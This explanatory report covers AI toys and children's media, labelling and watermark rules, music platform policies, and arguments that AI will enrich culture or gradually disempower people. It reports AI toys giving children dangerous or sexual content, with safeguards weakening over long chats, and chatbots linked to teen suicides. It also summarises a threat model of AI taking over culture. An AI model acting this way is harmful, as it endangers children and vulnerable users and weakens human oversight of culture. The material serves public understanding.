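An AI toy usually sends a child's words over the internet to a language model and reads the reply aloud. In 2025 the American consumer group PIRG tested several. Kumma, a teddy bear that used OpenAI's GPT-4o, told testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and discussed sexual fetishes. Its safeguards weakened in longer conversations. The maker, FoloToy, suspended sales, and OpenAI cut off the company's access, but the bear was soon on sale again. The testers were adults looking for faults, so the test does not show how often a child would hear such things.

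Toys can also fail in ordinary play. University of Cambridge researchers watched young children use Gabbo, a soft toy with a chatbot. When a five-year-old told it "I love you", it answered with a reminder to follow the guidelines. Privacy is another problem. In January 2026 security researchers found that the toy company Bondu had left about 50,000 conversations with children accessible to anyone with a Google account.

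Story generators make a picture book from a short description. Google's Gemini has offered ten-page illustrated stories with narration since August 2025. A parent could ask for one about her son's first visit to the dentist. Such personal details may help children learn. In a small 2014 experiment by Natalia Kucirkova and colleagues, preschool children learned more new words from the personalized parts of a book than from the rest. However, people made the books in that experiment, and a generator may add mistakes.

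The evidence for carefully designed talking characters is stronger. Ying Xu and colleagues (2022) had 117 children aged three to six listen to a story. An AI narrator that asked questions and responded to the answers improved their understanding about as much as a person who did the same. Xu's team later worked with PBS Kids on science videos whose main character could talk with the viewer, and children learned more from these than from the ordinary version. The characters kept to a lesson that people had planned, unlike Kumma, which could talk about anything.

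### Older children and chatbots

In Pew's 2025 survey of parents, about one in ten said their child aged 5 to 12 used chatbots, though some parents may not know if their child does. In a Pew survey later that year, 64 percent of teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they used chatbots. In another 2025 survey, by the non-profit Common Sense Media, 72 percent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, and about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships.

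The effect of AI help on schoolwork depends largely on the chatbot's design. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Those who used an ordinary chatbot later scored 17 percent lower on an exam taken without it than students who had no AI help. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

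The most serious allegations concern suicide. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued, and the company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court ruled on whether the chatbot had contributed to his death. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, have brought a similar case against OpenAI, which denies responsibility. The studies of companions and loneliness had adult participants, so they can't settle how such conversations affect teenagers.

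### Rules for children's media and chatbots

YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI video, but not AI cartoons, which young children mostly see. It often acts after outsiders complain. When the *Times* sent YouTube five channels as examples, the company stopped them from earning advertising revenue and blocked them from YouTube Kids.

*YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 YouTube had terminated 16 channels with 4.7 billion views and was testing viewer surveys to identify AI slop. Toddlers can't fill in surveys, though the method may work for adults' videos. Some creators who don't show their faces in their videos say the campaign penalizes them too.

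In April 2026 more than 200 groups and experts signed a letter, organized by Fairplay, asking YouTube to ban AI videos from YouTube Kids (Fortune, 2026). DIGIT lists further demands, including a ban on AI-generated "Made for Kids" videos and a switch that lets parents turn off all AI content. *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* (Oisin, 2026) reports that YouTube still did not block AI content in November. Parents can restrict YouTube Kids to videos they have approved, but this takes time, and parents often use videos to free up time. Lowenstein objects less to AI itself than to programmes made without regard for how children develop. He thinks AI could help translate good programmes into dozens of languages, which a complete ban would prevent.

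Chatbot companies have gone further in restricting teenagers' access. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it redesigned them, and Snap lets parents stop its chatbot from answering their children, according to UA.News' *Pinterest allows parents to limit AI content for teens*. Pinterest now lets parents limit how much AI content appears in a teenager's feed.

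Laws for minors mostly concern data and conversations with chatbots. Changes to the COPPA rules in 2025 require American companies to get separate parental consent before giving a young child's data to others for training AI. California's companion chatbot law requires services to remind users they know are minors every three hours to take a break, and to guard against sexually explicit material. The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age in ways that cause significant harm, which is unlikely to cover errors such as a misspelled state name. Australia has barred under-16s from holding YouTube accounts since December 2025, though they can still watch without one.

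### What no long-term study has measured

AI video for toddlers became common only recently, so the first children who grew up with it are just reaching school age. No long-term study has measured whether it affects their speech, attention or ability to tell real events from invented ones, or whether children who confide in an AI toy later find friendship easier or harder. Simply comparing heavy and light viewers would not isolate the effect of the videos, because families who rely on YouTube often differ from others in income and childcare.

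Researchers could not ethically assign toddlers to watch more AI slop, but they could help some families avoid it and compare their children with others a few years later. The switch that Fairplay wants would make this experiment much easier.

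## What governments and platforms do about AI-made and AI-ranked culture

Governments and platforms can tell people which works were made by AI, change what recommenders show, restrict what a service accepts or pays for, or fund human artists. Labels are the most common response, partly because labeling a work doesn't remove it from the market.

### Labels and hidden marks in the EU

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since August 2, 2026. An amending law, the Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), it made only a narrow exception to the transparency duties, giving AI companies until December 2, 2026 to start marking the output of generators that were already on the market. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent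 of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A company that provides a generator must put a machine-readable mark in its output and give the public a way to detect it. Anyone who uses AI professionally must put a visible label on a deep fake, meaning AI-made pictures, sound or video that could pass as authentic. Text needs a visible label only if it informs the public about a matter of public interest and nobody has both checked it and taken editorial responsibility for it. The table applies these rules to examples from guidelines the European Commission (2026) published in July.

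| Work | Hidden mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated fantasy novel | Yes | No |
| Self-published AI book on climate change that nobody competent has reviewed | Yes | Yes |
| AI song in the style of an existing artist | Yes | Yes, but it must not spoil the song |
| AI picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower | Yes | No |
| Playlist that a recommender has chosen | No | No |

Much AI fiction and fantasy art therefore needs no visible label, and a reader who wonders whether AI wrote a novel has to run it through a detection tool.

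Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code. Signatories promise to make their marks as hard to remove as they can and to offer a detector with understandable results (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). By November 18, 266 organizations had signed, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. The music generators Suno and Udio and the image generator Midjourney were not on the European Commission's list (2026), but the law still applies to their services in Europe.

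### How a watermark works and fails

A mark in a file's metadata disappears when somebody takes a screenshot. A watermark is harder to remove because it alters the work itself. In a method for text by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), a secret key sorts the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words afresh before each word, and the model slightly favours green ones. Readers notice nothing, but software with the key can count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, the test for a text with T words, of which G are green, is:

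z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

The result, z, is the number of standard deviations between the text's count of green words and the count expected by chance. If 130 of 200 words are green, z is about 4.2, and fewer than one in 50,000 human texts of that length would have at least that many. If 13 of 20 words are green, the proportion is the same but z is only 1.3, and about one human text in eight would have at least that many. A watermark therefore can't reliably identify a slogan or a haiku. Rewording also weakens it. If somebody replaced half of the 200 words, about 115 would be green, and about one human text in 50 would have at least that many.

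Google is working with OpenAI, Apple and other companies on its SynthID watermark, according to Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. But anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. Platforms then have to rely on detectors that look for patterns common in AI output, and these detectors sometimes flag human work as AI-made.

### China's stricter system

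China has required both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video since September 2025. The central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) also require platforms to check what users upload. A post gets one label if its metadata shows that it is AI-generated, a more cautious one if only the user says so, and a third, "suspected", if the platform only finds traces of AI. Users can ask for output without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, but the AI service must then keep a log for at least six months.

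The government enforces these rules. In February 2026 regulators announced that they had penalized 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content, according to TechNode (2026). In April they penalized the video app CapCut and two other apps for labelling failures. Short-video platforms now make users choose a label before publishing, and six of them added labels to over 600,000 videos, including staged and fictional ones, in about a month, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace regulator tightens rules on short-form video content labeling* (2026). These figures do not show how much AI content remains unlabelled or whether viewers are misled less often.

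### What labels change

Labels can help people recognize AI content, but they can also mislead. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling under EU law, cites research in which labels made people doubt true claims that came with AI content and believe misleading AI content that had no label.

The second effect matters because much AI content has no label. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) reports that 58 percent of the AI content in its first TikTok sample was unlabelled, and 41 percent in a second sample in late June 2025. In a hypothetical feed of 300 videos, where 100 are AI-generated and 41 of those are unlabelled, a viewer who took a missing label as proof that a video was real would misjudge 41 of the 241 unlabelled videos, or 17 percent.

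Creators may avoid labels because they fear losing viewers. Some studies have found less engagement with labelled content, but the TikTok audit found no significant difference. However, the audit compared different videos, and viewers may have missed disclosures in hashtags or descriptions. YouTube and Spotify say they do not reduce a work's reach because its maker disclosed AI use, according to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026). On those services, a label will therefore affect a work's success mainly if it changes how audiences respond.

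Too many kinds of label could also make people ignore them. Meta has warned that a growing array of labels could end up "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land. Meta has its own reason to want fewer labels, since it would have to apply many of them.

### "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" songs

In July 2026 the record industry's main trade bodies, the IFPI and the American RIAA, proposed two voluntary labels for recordings. The IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026) defines a recording as "AI-generated" if AI made all or most of its creative elements. A recording is "AI-assisted" if people performed the lead vocal and main instruments but AI made some other expressive parts. According to Smithsonian Magazine, an AI lead vocal alone makes a song "AI-generated".

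The labels ignore lyrics and composition. Xania Monet's songs would count as AI-generated because Suno generates the vocals, although Telisha Jones writes the words. A song that a chatbot wrote and a human band recorded would need no label. Apple Music's tags are more informative because they cover the recording, composition, artwork and video separately. Record labels and distributors apply these tags themselves, and Apple plans to make them mandatory for new releases, according to PYMNTS's *Who Made This Song?*. In August, Spotify began asking artists to say whether they are human or AI (Carman, 2026, *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI*), though someone who uploads AI songs for fraud has little reason to answer honestly.

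### Feeds without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms, except those run by small companies, to explain the main factors in their recommendations. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that does not use profiling. China has required recommendation services to offer a similar option since 2022.

A company can offer a non-profiled feed, as required, and still make it inconvenient to use. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, because Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the profiled feed. The court ordered Meta to keep a user's choice of feed when they reopened the app.

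The experiments on X and Meta's platforms suggest that this right will do little to change the opinions of people who already use a profiled feed, since they keep following the same accounts. It might matter more for new users. TikTok's alternative feed shows videos that are popular in the user's area and worldwide, which helps works that are already succeeding. The law does not require the alternative to be more varied or better for users.

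### Canada's streaming law

Discoverability rules require services to make certain works easy to find. Canada has used radio quotas for this since the 1970s. Stations must play a minimum share of Canadian music, now generally 35 percent for popular music, and French-language stations must play mostly songs in French. Some stations met the quota by playing Canadian songs when few people were listening, so the regulator added a separate requirement for weekday daytime.

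The Online Streaming Act of 2023 extended Canada's broadcasting rules to services such as Netflix and Spotify. Under the Act, they should promote and recommend Canadian works in English, French and Indigenous languages. The regulator, the CRTC, can set conditions on how services present Canadian works, but it can't order them to use a particular algorithm. A service could therefore add a row of Canadian films, feature them in search results, or adjust its ranking score.

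A service could also comply by putting the required works where few people look. In a news experiment by D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues, the bottom article received less than half as many clicks as the top one. To prevent services from doing this, a regulator would have to measure how often people see or choose Canadian works, which requires data from the platforms.

Some YouTube creators feared that promotion at home would hurt them abroad. Suppose 60 percent of French-language rock fans finish a Quebec band's video, but only 10 percent of other viewers do. If YouTube shows it to 100 fans, 60 percent finish it. If a rule makes YouTube also show it to 300 other Canadians, the overall rate falls to 22.5 percent:

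(60 + 30) / (100 + 300) = 0.225

A recommender that used the overall rate would then rank the video lower elsewhere, a mistake it would make less often if it distinguished fans from other viewers. In 2023 the Canadian government told the CRTC not to regulate the work of social media creators.

The best evidence on whether quotas work comes from older media. Fernando Ferreira and Joel Waldfogel (2013) studied pop charts in 22 countries and found that the preference for domestic music had grown, even as foreign music became easier to get. They thought radio quotas might explain part of this. But their data mostly come from a time when radio stations chose what people heard, and listeners can skip a recommendation much more easily than a song on the radio.

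In November 2025 Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, decided that a production counts as Canadian only if people, not AI, fill its key creative positions. Without this rule, a service could have met its Canadian-content obligations with cheap AI-made programmes set in Canada.

UNESCO's 2005 convention on cultural diversity recognizes governments' right to support local culture in these ways. An expert group under the convention has recommended an additional protocol on the digital environment. UNESCO warned in a February 2026 global report that generative AI could cut music creators' revenues by up to 24 percent by 2028. That figure matches the CISAC forecast, so it is probably not independent evidence. UNESCO can help governments agree on standards, but it can't fine a platform that ignores them.

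### Bans, exclusions and chart rules

Music services have very different policies on AI songs. Music Business Worldwide describes those of Deezer and TIDAL, and the digest Briefly describes Bandcamp's ban.

| Service | Policy | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Bandcamp | Bans music made wholly or in substantial part by AI and asks users to report it | Hide the use of AI |
| Deezer | Tags fully AI-generated tracks, does not recommend them, and plans to remove those used for fraud or unplayed for six months | Alter a track until the detector misses it |
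| TIDAL | Tags fully AI-generated tracks and pays them no royalties | Add enough human work that the track is no longer "fully" AI |
| Apple Music | Asks record labels and distributors to tag AI use | Leave off the tag |

Deezer's exclusion of AI tracks from its recommendations probably helps explain why they get so few streams there. But most uploaded songs attract few listeners anyway, and Deezer has not published a trial that measures the policy's effect by recommending AI tracks to some users and not to others.

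Detection errors do more harm under stricter policies. At Deezer's stated error rate, its detector could wrongly flag up to about 3,300 human-made tracks a year. An incorrect tag is embarrassing, but a musician would lose her royalties if TIDAL made a similar error.

Music charts and awards differ in whether they accept songs made with AI. In January 2026, a song credited to an artist called Jacub topped Spotify's Swedish chart, but IFPI's Swedish branch kept it out of the country's official chart because it was mainly AI-generated. The people behind Jacub objected that they had used AI only as a tool in their own creative process. By contrast, the AI act Breaking Rust topped one of Billboard's country sales charts in November 2025. The Grammys accept songs with AI elements, but only people can win, and their contribution must be meaningful. Wendel reports that 60 percent of people in the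 2026 Ipsos survey wanted fully AI-generated tracks kept out of major charts, while 41 percent of streaming users wanted to filter such music out.

### Levies and a basic income for artists

Some governments require streaming services to help fund local culture. In 2024 Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, ordered large services not affiliated with a Canadian broadcaster to contribute 5 percent of their Canadian revenue to funds for Canadian and Indigenous works. Several companies challenged the order in court, and in December a judge suspended payments while the case continued. France introduced a 1.2 percent levy on music streaming revenue the same year. Spotify responded by ending its support for two French festivals and raising its prices in France.

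The legal scholar Martin Senftleben (2023) proposed a levy on AI companies whose products can replace human literary and artistic work. Societies that represent artists would spend the money supporting them. The levy would avoid the need to trace each AI song to the works that influenced it, though someone would still have to decide which artists deserved support.

In 2022 Ireland began a trial that paid 2,000 artists and other creative workers €325 a week, or about €34 million a year in total. The government chose recipients by lottery from applicants who had shown that they worked in the arts, and it followed a control group of applicants who had missed out. An evaluation by the consultancy Alma Economics found that recipients' monthly income from the arts rose by more than €500 relative to the control group, while their income from other work fell by about €280. They apparently used the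 money to spend less time on other jobs and more on art.

The evaluation estimated the net cost at €72 million and the benefits at just over €100 million, or €1.39 in benefits for every euro spent. But almost €80 million of the benefits was a monetary value placed on recipients' improved well-being. Other people might also feel better with an extra €325 a week, so the ratio is weak evidence for giving artists priority. Participants also reported their own income and well-being, and losing the lottery may have disappointed the control group. The results on working time and arts income are more relevant to culture. In February 2026 the government announced a successor scheme, again with 2,000 places.

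Unlike bans and labels, a basic income does not require anyone to detect AI. It could help beginners keep practising when they lose small commissions to AI. But it does not help them find an audience, and paying every artist who needed help would cost far more than the pilot.

### Censorship, incumbents and blurred lines

Critics of content rules worry about censorship, and China gives them good reason. In 2026 the regulator that enforces labelling there also ran a campaign against AI "digital swill", which it defined partly by "harmful values" and "distorted cultural narratives" (Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026)). China's hidden labels include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content, which, together with the logs, could help officials identify an anonymous satirist. Labels don't have to reveal this much. The European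 Commission's guidelines do not require a record of a work's full history, and they let satirists label deep fakes less prominently.

Rules can also protect established companies. The major record companies helped design the AI labels, and Universal and Warner have licensing deals with music generators. A songwriter who can't sing may depend on an AI voice, while a star can hire musicians and qualify for the milder "AI-assisted" label. But associations of independent record companies also support the AI labels, which don't stop anyone from selling a song. The objection is stronger against Bandcamp's ban, which could exclude such a songwriter even if she wrote every word and melody herself.

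The dispute over Jacub shows that any line between AI-assisted and AI-generated work will separate some similar songs. Platforms can reduce the harm this causes by reserving their strictest penalties for behaviour they can judge without drawing that line. For example, Deezer can identify streams played by bots and withhold payment for them, whether a person or a model made the song.

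## The case that AI abundance enriches culture

Some people expect large numbers of AI works to make culture richer. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that "the creative arts will enter a golden age" because AI will let artists realize their visions faster and on a larger scale. When OpenAI launched Sora 2 in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted a "Cambrian explosion" of creativity. Both men lead businesses that profit from AI, but economists have developed a more careful version of the argument.

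The argument is that AI makes it cheap to write a novel or score a film, so people without money, training or connections can do it. More attempts lead to more unexpected successes. Creators can also make works for audiences that were once too small to cover the cost, such as readers of a language with a few thousand speakers. Finally, AI can find ideas that people had missed, and people can then build on them.

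### Waldfogel's argument

The economist Joel Waldfogel developed the argument about unexpected successes before generative AI, to explain what happened to music after 1999. That year the file-sharing service Napster let people copy almost any song for free, and American revenue from recorded music later fell by more than half. The number of new recordings still tripled between 2000 and 2008, despite widespread fears that good music would no longer pay. Waldfogel (2017), in *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age*, attributes this to lower costs. By an industry estimate, a record label spent about $1 million to release an album by a new artist. With a computer and a cheap microphone, an artist could record a song at home and put it on iTunes for about $10.

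Lower costs help listeners most when nobody can predict which works will succeed. Suppose releasing an album costs $50,000, and a label rejects one because it expects the album to earn only $30,000. If the cost falls to $10,000, somebody releases it. Labels often guess wrong, so one of the albums added this way might earn $500,000. If labels always predicted correctly, all of these albums would earn less than $50,000. The same happens with books. *Why the Digital Era Is a Boon for Pop Culture*, in strategy+business, repeats Waldfogel's examples of *The Martian* and *Still Alice*, two novels that were originally self-published.

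Aguiar and Waldfogel (2016), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, estimated this effect from digital song sales. They measured consumer surplus, the difference between what people were willing to pay and what they paid. If labels had known which songs would sell, listeners would have gained little from the tripling of new songs, because the extra songs would all have been minor. If labels had to guess from information such as an artist's past sales, the gain was nearly 20 times as large. The ratio depends on how well labels can predict success, which is hard to know.

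### When the added works are worse

AI can change the quality of works as well as their number. Suppose people write 1,000 novels a year, and the novels' quality follows a bell curve. A novel is good if it is more than one standard deviation above the human average, and outstanding if it is more than two above. AI then adds 4,000 novels, whose quality varies just as much but may be lower on average.

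| Novels available | Good or better | Outstanding |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human novels | 159 | 23 |
| With 4,000 AI novels of the same average quality | 793 | 114 |
| With 4,000 AI novels, one standard deviation worse on average | 250 | 28 |
| With 4,000 AI novels, two standard deviations worse on average | 164 | 23 |

Readers get five times as many outstanding books if the AI novels are as good as human ones, but almost nothing from the AI novels if they are much worse.

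Readers also have to find the good novels. When the AI novels are one standard deviation worse on average, about one novel in 180 is outstanding, compared with one in 44 before. A reader who picked at random would be worse off, even though there are more outstanding novels in total.

Music listeners apparently found some of the new works. Aguiar and Waldfogel report that independent labels and new artists account for a growing share of the best-selling music, and they credit online reviews and personalized services. A radio station that tries out a new song uses the time of thousands of listeners, while a streaming service can try it on a few people who are likely to enjoy it. The growing share does not show that listeners find most of the good works. In the Music Lab experiment, all but the best and worst songs could either succeed or fail.

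### The test with AI books

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, applied the argument to e-books on Amazon. They compared the consumer surplus from all books released in a year with the surplus from only those without detected AI text. Including the AI books raised the surplus by 0.4 percent in 2023, 3.3 percent in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025. These gains are small for a period in which monthly releases tripled. As the number of releases grew, the 200 most popular new books in each category each month did not measurably improve, but books below that rank became more popular. The table's third row shows a similar pattern, with many more good novels but few more outstanding ones.

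The estimate has changed a great deal. In the paper's first version, from January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel thought the gain could eventually reach a quarter to a half, but they had not yet checked individual books for AI text. They also measure quality by how many people rated a book, ignore the time readers spend sorting through poor books, and assume that the same human books would have appeared without AI. That assumption may not hold for long if authors keep earning less per book.

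Other findings support the advocates. AI books became more popular relative to human ones between 2023 and 2025. Much of the remaining gap in popularity exists because less successful authors are more likely to use AI. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the gap shrank to a little over a third of its size.

AI books sometimes succeed unexpectedly, though less often than human books. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample, books with over 25 percent AI text were less than half as likely as books with none to reach the top 5 percent by early sales. But eight such books under one byline earned $1.7 million before Amazon's cut. Among the best-selling AI books, those that earned more also reused more rare phrases from earlier books, so some of their success may come from borrowing.

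### Machine discoveries that people keep

The clearest case of people learning from a machine is Go, where professionals played better after AlphaGo. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that younger players gained more than older ones from the Go programs that became publicly available in 2017. But Lee Sedol called AI "an entity that cannot be defeated" when he retired in 2019.

Brinkmann and his co-authors tested whether people would keep a machine's discovery after the machine was gone. In their game, players made ten moves through a network, and each move gained or lost points. The best strategy was to accept three 50-point losses to reach seven 400-point gains, for a total of 2,650. Players who avoided losses could score at most 2,000.

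The researchers divided 1,155 people into 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three players in the first generation were machines that had trained on the game. Later players saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing which were machines.

Only one person in 600 discovered the best strategy in the groups without machines. When groups included machines, 90 percent of the second generation chose to learn from one. People in nine of these 15 groups were still using the strategy in the last generation, while the other six groups lost it. Between 30 and 50 percent of the later players understood the strategy well enough to explain it in writing.

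People kept the strategy because they could learn it in a few minutes and see from the scores that it worked. In pilot experiments, people found simpler strategies without help and could not learn or pass on strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. In a simulation, the machines' advantage disappeared when learners chose at random whom to copy.

Art rarely meets these conditions. A novelist who tries a plot device invented by a machine gets no score, and readers may disagree about whether it works. Even a clear success may teach people little. Brinkmann and his co-authors cite AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes very accurately but has not yet given scientists new intuitions about them.

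### Who gains access

AI has helped many newcomers publish. In eight book categories that Reimers and Waldfogel studied, more than 40 percent of recent books by authors who debuted after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10 percent for established authors. But few people may read these books. In the same categories, Reimers and Waldfogel found 36 authors who had started in 2024 or 2025 and already released at least 50 books each. One had published 456 books, which had 37 ratings in total, and the other 35 authors had no ratings.

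Amateurs may value making something even if nobody buys it. Suno said in late 2025 that nearly 100 million people had made music with its generator. Sales figures don't measure the benefit of making a song for a friend's birthday.

The evidence on disabled creators is promising but thin. Mina Huh and colleagues (2023) built a tool that describes and compares AI-generated pictures in words, and 12 blind or partially sighted creators found it made choosing between pictures easier. The country singer Randy Travis, who lost most of his speech after a stroke in 2013, released a song in 2024 in which AI made another singer's performance sound like him. These cases do not show how many disabled people can now make works they could not have made before.

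Cheaper translation could help readers of small languages. Suppose translating a novel costs $8,000 and the publisher earns $4 a copy. The publisher needs 2,000 buyers to break even. If a translator can revise an AI draft for $2,000, 500 buyers are enough. Many books remain untranslated. When Amazon introduced AI translation for self-published books in 2025, it said fewer than 5 percent of the titles on its site were available in more than one language.

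AI translation now covers many languages that earlier software did not. Google Translate added 110 languages in 2024, with more than 614 million speakers by Google's count. That year, Google also reported that its Gemini 1.5 Pro model could translate English into Kalamang, an Indonesian language with fewer than 200 speakers, after reading a grammar book and other reference material. The model did about as well as a person who had learned from the same material.

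Bad translations can harm a small language, however. The administrator of the Greenlandic Wikipedia asked for its closure in 2025 because people who did not speak Greenlandic had filled it with machine translations. Revival also depends on people who want to speak the language. The last native speaker of Manx died in 1974, and islanders revived it through classes and a Manx-language primary school, long before Google Translate included it.

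### Objections and replies

People have limited time to read and listen, so new works mostly take attention from existing ones. Advocates can reply that people still benefit if they spend that time on works they like better. The small gain from AI books weakly supports this reply.

Similarity is a more serious problem, because 4,000 versions of one plot are not 4,000 separate attempts. Reimers and Waldfogel's estimate for 2025 ranges from 9.8 percent if readers regard books as fairly distinct to 3.2 percent if they regard them as close substitutes. Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee (2024) examined over 4 million pictures by more than 50,000 artists. They found that after artists adopted AI, the subjects of their most original pictures became more novel, but their subjects became less novel on average. Their visual styles also became less novel.

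The reply about displaced professionals is stronger for books than for pictures. Reimers and Waldfogel found that established authors have released more books since language models arrived. But AI images crowded out other images in the marketplace that Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied. Research cited by Reimers and Waldfogel also found that established artists on Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art, produced less after image generators appeared. Consumer surplus does not include these artists' losses.

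The benefits to audiences may also shrink. In a 2017 interview with the American Economic Association, Waldfogel said that the golden age of digital media might be partly temporary, because authors had a stock of unpublished books to release and companies such as Netflix and Amazon were spending heavily to compete. With AI, professionals could also settle for lower quality, as many illustrators did in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

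### Photography, recorded music and sampling

Advocates often compare fears about AI with earlier alarms that proved exaggerated. In 1859 the poet Charles Baudelaire called photography art's deadliest enemy. Painting survived, and photography became an art form, but many portrait painters lost their trade. According to the art historian Aaron Scharf, the Royal Academy in London exhibited about 300 miniatures in 1830 and 33 in 1870.

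The composer John Philip Sousa warned in 1906 that recorded music would discourage people from learning to play and sing. Recordings later helped jazz and blues reach listeners around the world. But when films gained sound in the late 1920s, thousands of American cinema musicians lost their jobs. In 1942 their union stopped its members from making records. The strike ended after record companies agreed to pay into a fund that hired musicians for free public concerts.

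Hip-hop producers created a new kind of music by sampling, or building tracks from pieces of existing records. In 1991 an American judge ruled against the rapper Biz Markie for using a sample without permission. Licensing then became normal, and albums made from dozens of samples became too expensive for many producers.

These examples support the claims that art survives new technology and that audiences come to value works critics first dismissed. They also show that fears for particular workers can be justified, and that unions and courts can change who gets paid.

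The comparison is weaker in other respects. An image generator has to learn from existing pictures, whereas a camera works without any paintings. A producer can find and pay the owner of a sampled record, but nobody can reliably trace a generated song to the recordings that influenced it. Photography and recording also created jobs that only people could do at the time, such as portrait photographer and sound engineer. AI may be able to do many of the new jobs it creates, so the earlier cases are weak evidence that displaced creators will find other creative work.

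## The argument that AI-run culture disempowers people

A photograph or a record depends on people to make it, keep it and spread it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue that this dependence has kept culture roughly in line with human interests. They think AI could end the dependence step by step, without any AI system trying to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) made the same case at a machine-learning conference in *Position*. Both versions rely on reasoning and examples rather than new data.

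### The argument about human hosts

The part about culture has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Ideas, practices and works have always needed people to remember, repeat and choose them.
2. This need favoured variants that helped people, such as recipes, crafts and ways of settling disputes, because communities that used them did well.
3. It also limited the harm from bad variants, because communities that their own culture ruined lost out to others, and the culture usually disappeared with them.
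4. AI can replace people in making, spreading and choosing variants.
5. So as AI takes over these roles, a variant can do people more harm and still spread.

Kulveit and his co-authors argue that culture's need for human hosts ruled out the worst outcomes, and that people could also steer culture deliberately through teaching and criticism. They don't claim that culture used to be good for everyone, because they think cultural evolution no more aims at human happiness than natural selection aims at the welfare of animals.

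In *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Kulveit compares harmful beliefs to viruses. Viruses that kill their hosts too quickly tend to spread poorly because they have little time to infect anyone else. This limit doesn't apply to a species that the virus infects only occasionally, because the virus doesn't depend on that species to spread. He argues that a belief that spread mainly among AI systems could similarly ruin the people who adopted it and keep spreading.

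Suppose each follower of a mild sect recruits one person a year for ten years. A harsher sect is twice as persuasive but ruins its followers after six months, so each recruits only one person and the sect never grows. If AI accounts did the recruiting instead, at the same yearly rates, and kept recruiting whatever happened to the followers, the harsher sect would gain twice as many recruits as the mild one.

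Removing a limit on harm does not by itself create pressure towards harm. One reader of Kulveit's essay asked why ideas that spread among AI systems would tend to harm people, rather than spread regardless of whether they do. Kulveit expects the most successful of these ideas to lead people to spend money and effort spreading them further.

Kulveit gives a harmless example of the process so far. In May 2024 Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off, an idea from an old joke on Reddit. A journalist wrote about trying it, and AI systems were soon citing the article to recommend an eighth of a cup of glue. Kulveit says the article had entered their training data, but a search system could have retrieved it instead. Cooks did not take up the recipe, so people still filtered out the bad idea.

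### The argument about speed

*Gradual Disempowerment* also claims that faster cultural change would be dangerous even if people remained the audience. AI could test conspiracy theories, political stories and moral codes as companies already test their feeds, and find ones that appeal to people but harm them. Practices that evolved over centuries to balance competing interests could disappear before anyone understood what they were for. People would also have less time to develop cultural "antibodies", such as the habit of distrusting an email from a stranger who offers a fortune.

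This claim needs fewer assumptions than the one about hosts, since it does not require culture to spread among machines. Its weak point is that defences may speed up too. Software now blocks most spam before anyone reads it, while Community Notes on X often appear only after a false post has spread. Faster change probably helps the harmful variants in some cases and the defences in others.

### Why people would hand culture over

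AI could come to run culture without anyone planning it. Many people lack a friend, mentor or therapist with endless patience, and AI can supply a version of each. It also makes cheap, personal stories and songs, even if the best human ones are better. People took decades to become wary of spam and social media addiction, and they have had little time to do the same with convincing fake videos or romantic chatbots.

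Network effects could then make it hard to avoid using AI. If most discussion and entertainment passed through AI, a person who refused to use it would miss much of both. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that some parts of culture could become as hard to approach without AI as the legal system is without a lawyer.

The evidence for these pressures is uneven. Many people already use AI companions, so there is real demand for patient company. Network effects are harder to find. Someone who avoids AI songs on Deezer misses very little of what other people are playing, because genuine listening to them is rare.

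### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, human culture thrives but loses influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Digital media and modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional art and share knowledge between tribes, yet their cultures remain marginal within modern states. In a similar future, AI systems would make most films, lessons and news, choose which ones each user sees, and explain them. Human artists would work in niches, direct AI systems or make works to suit AI readers. According to the paper, this is not obviously bad in itself, but it would leave people less able to correct a harmful trend.

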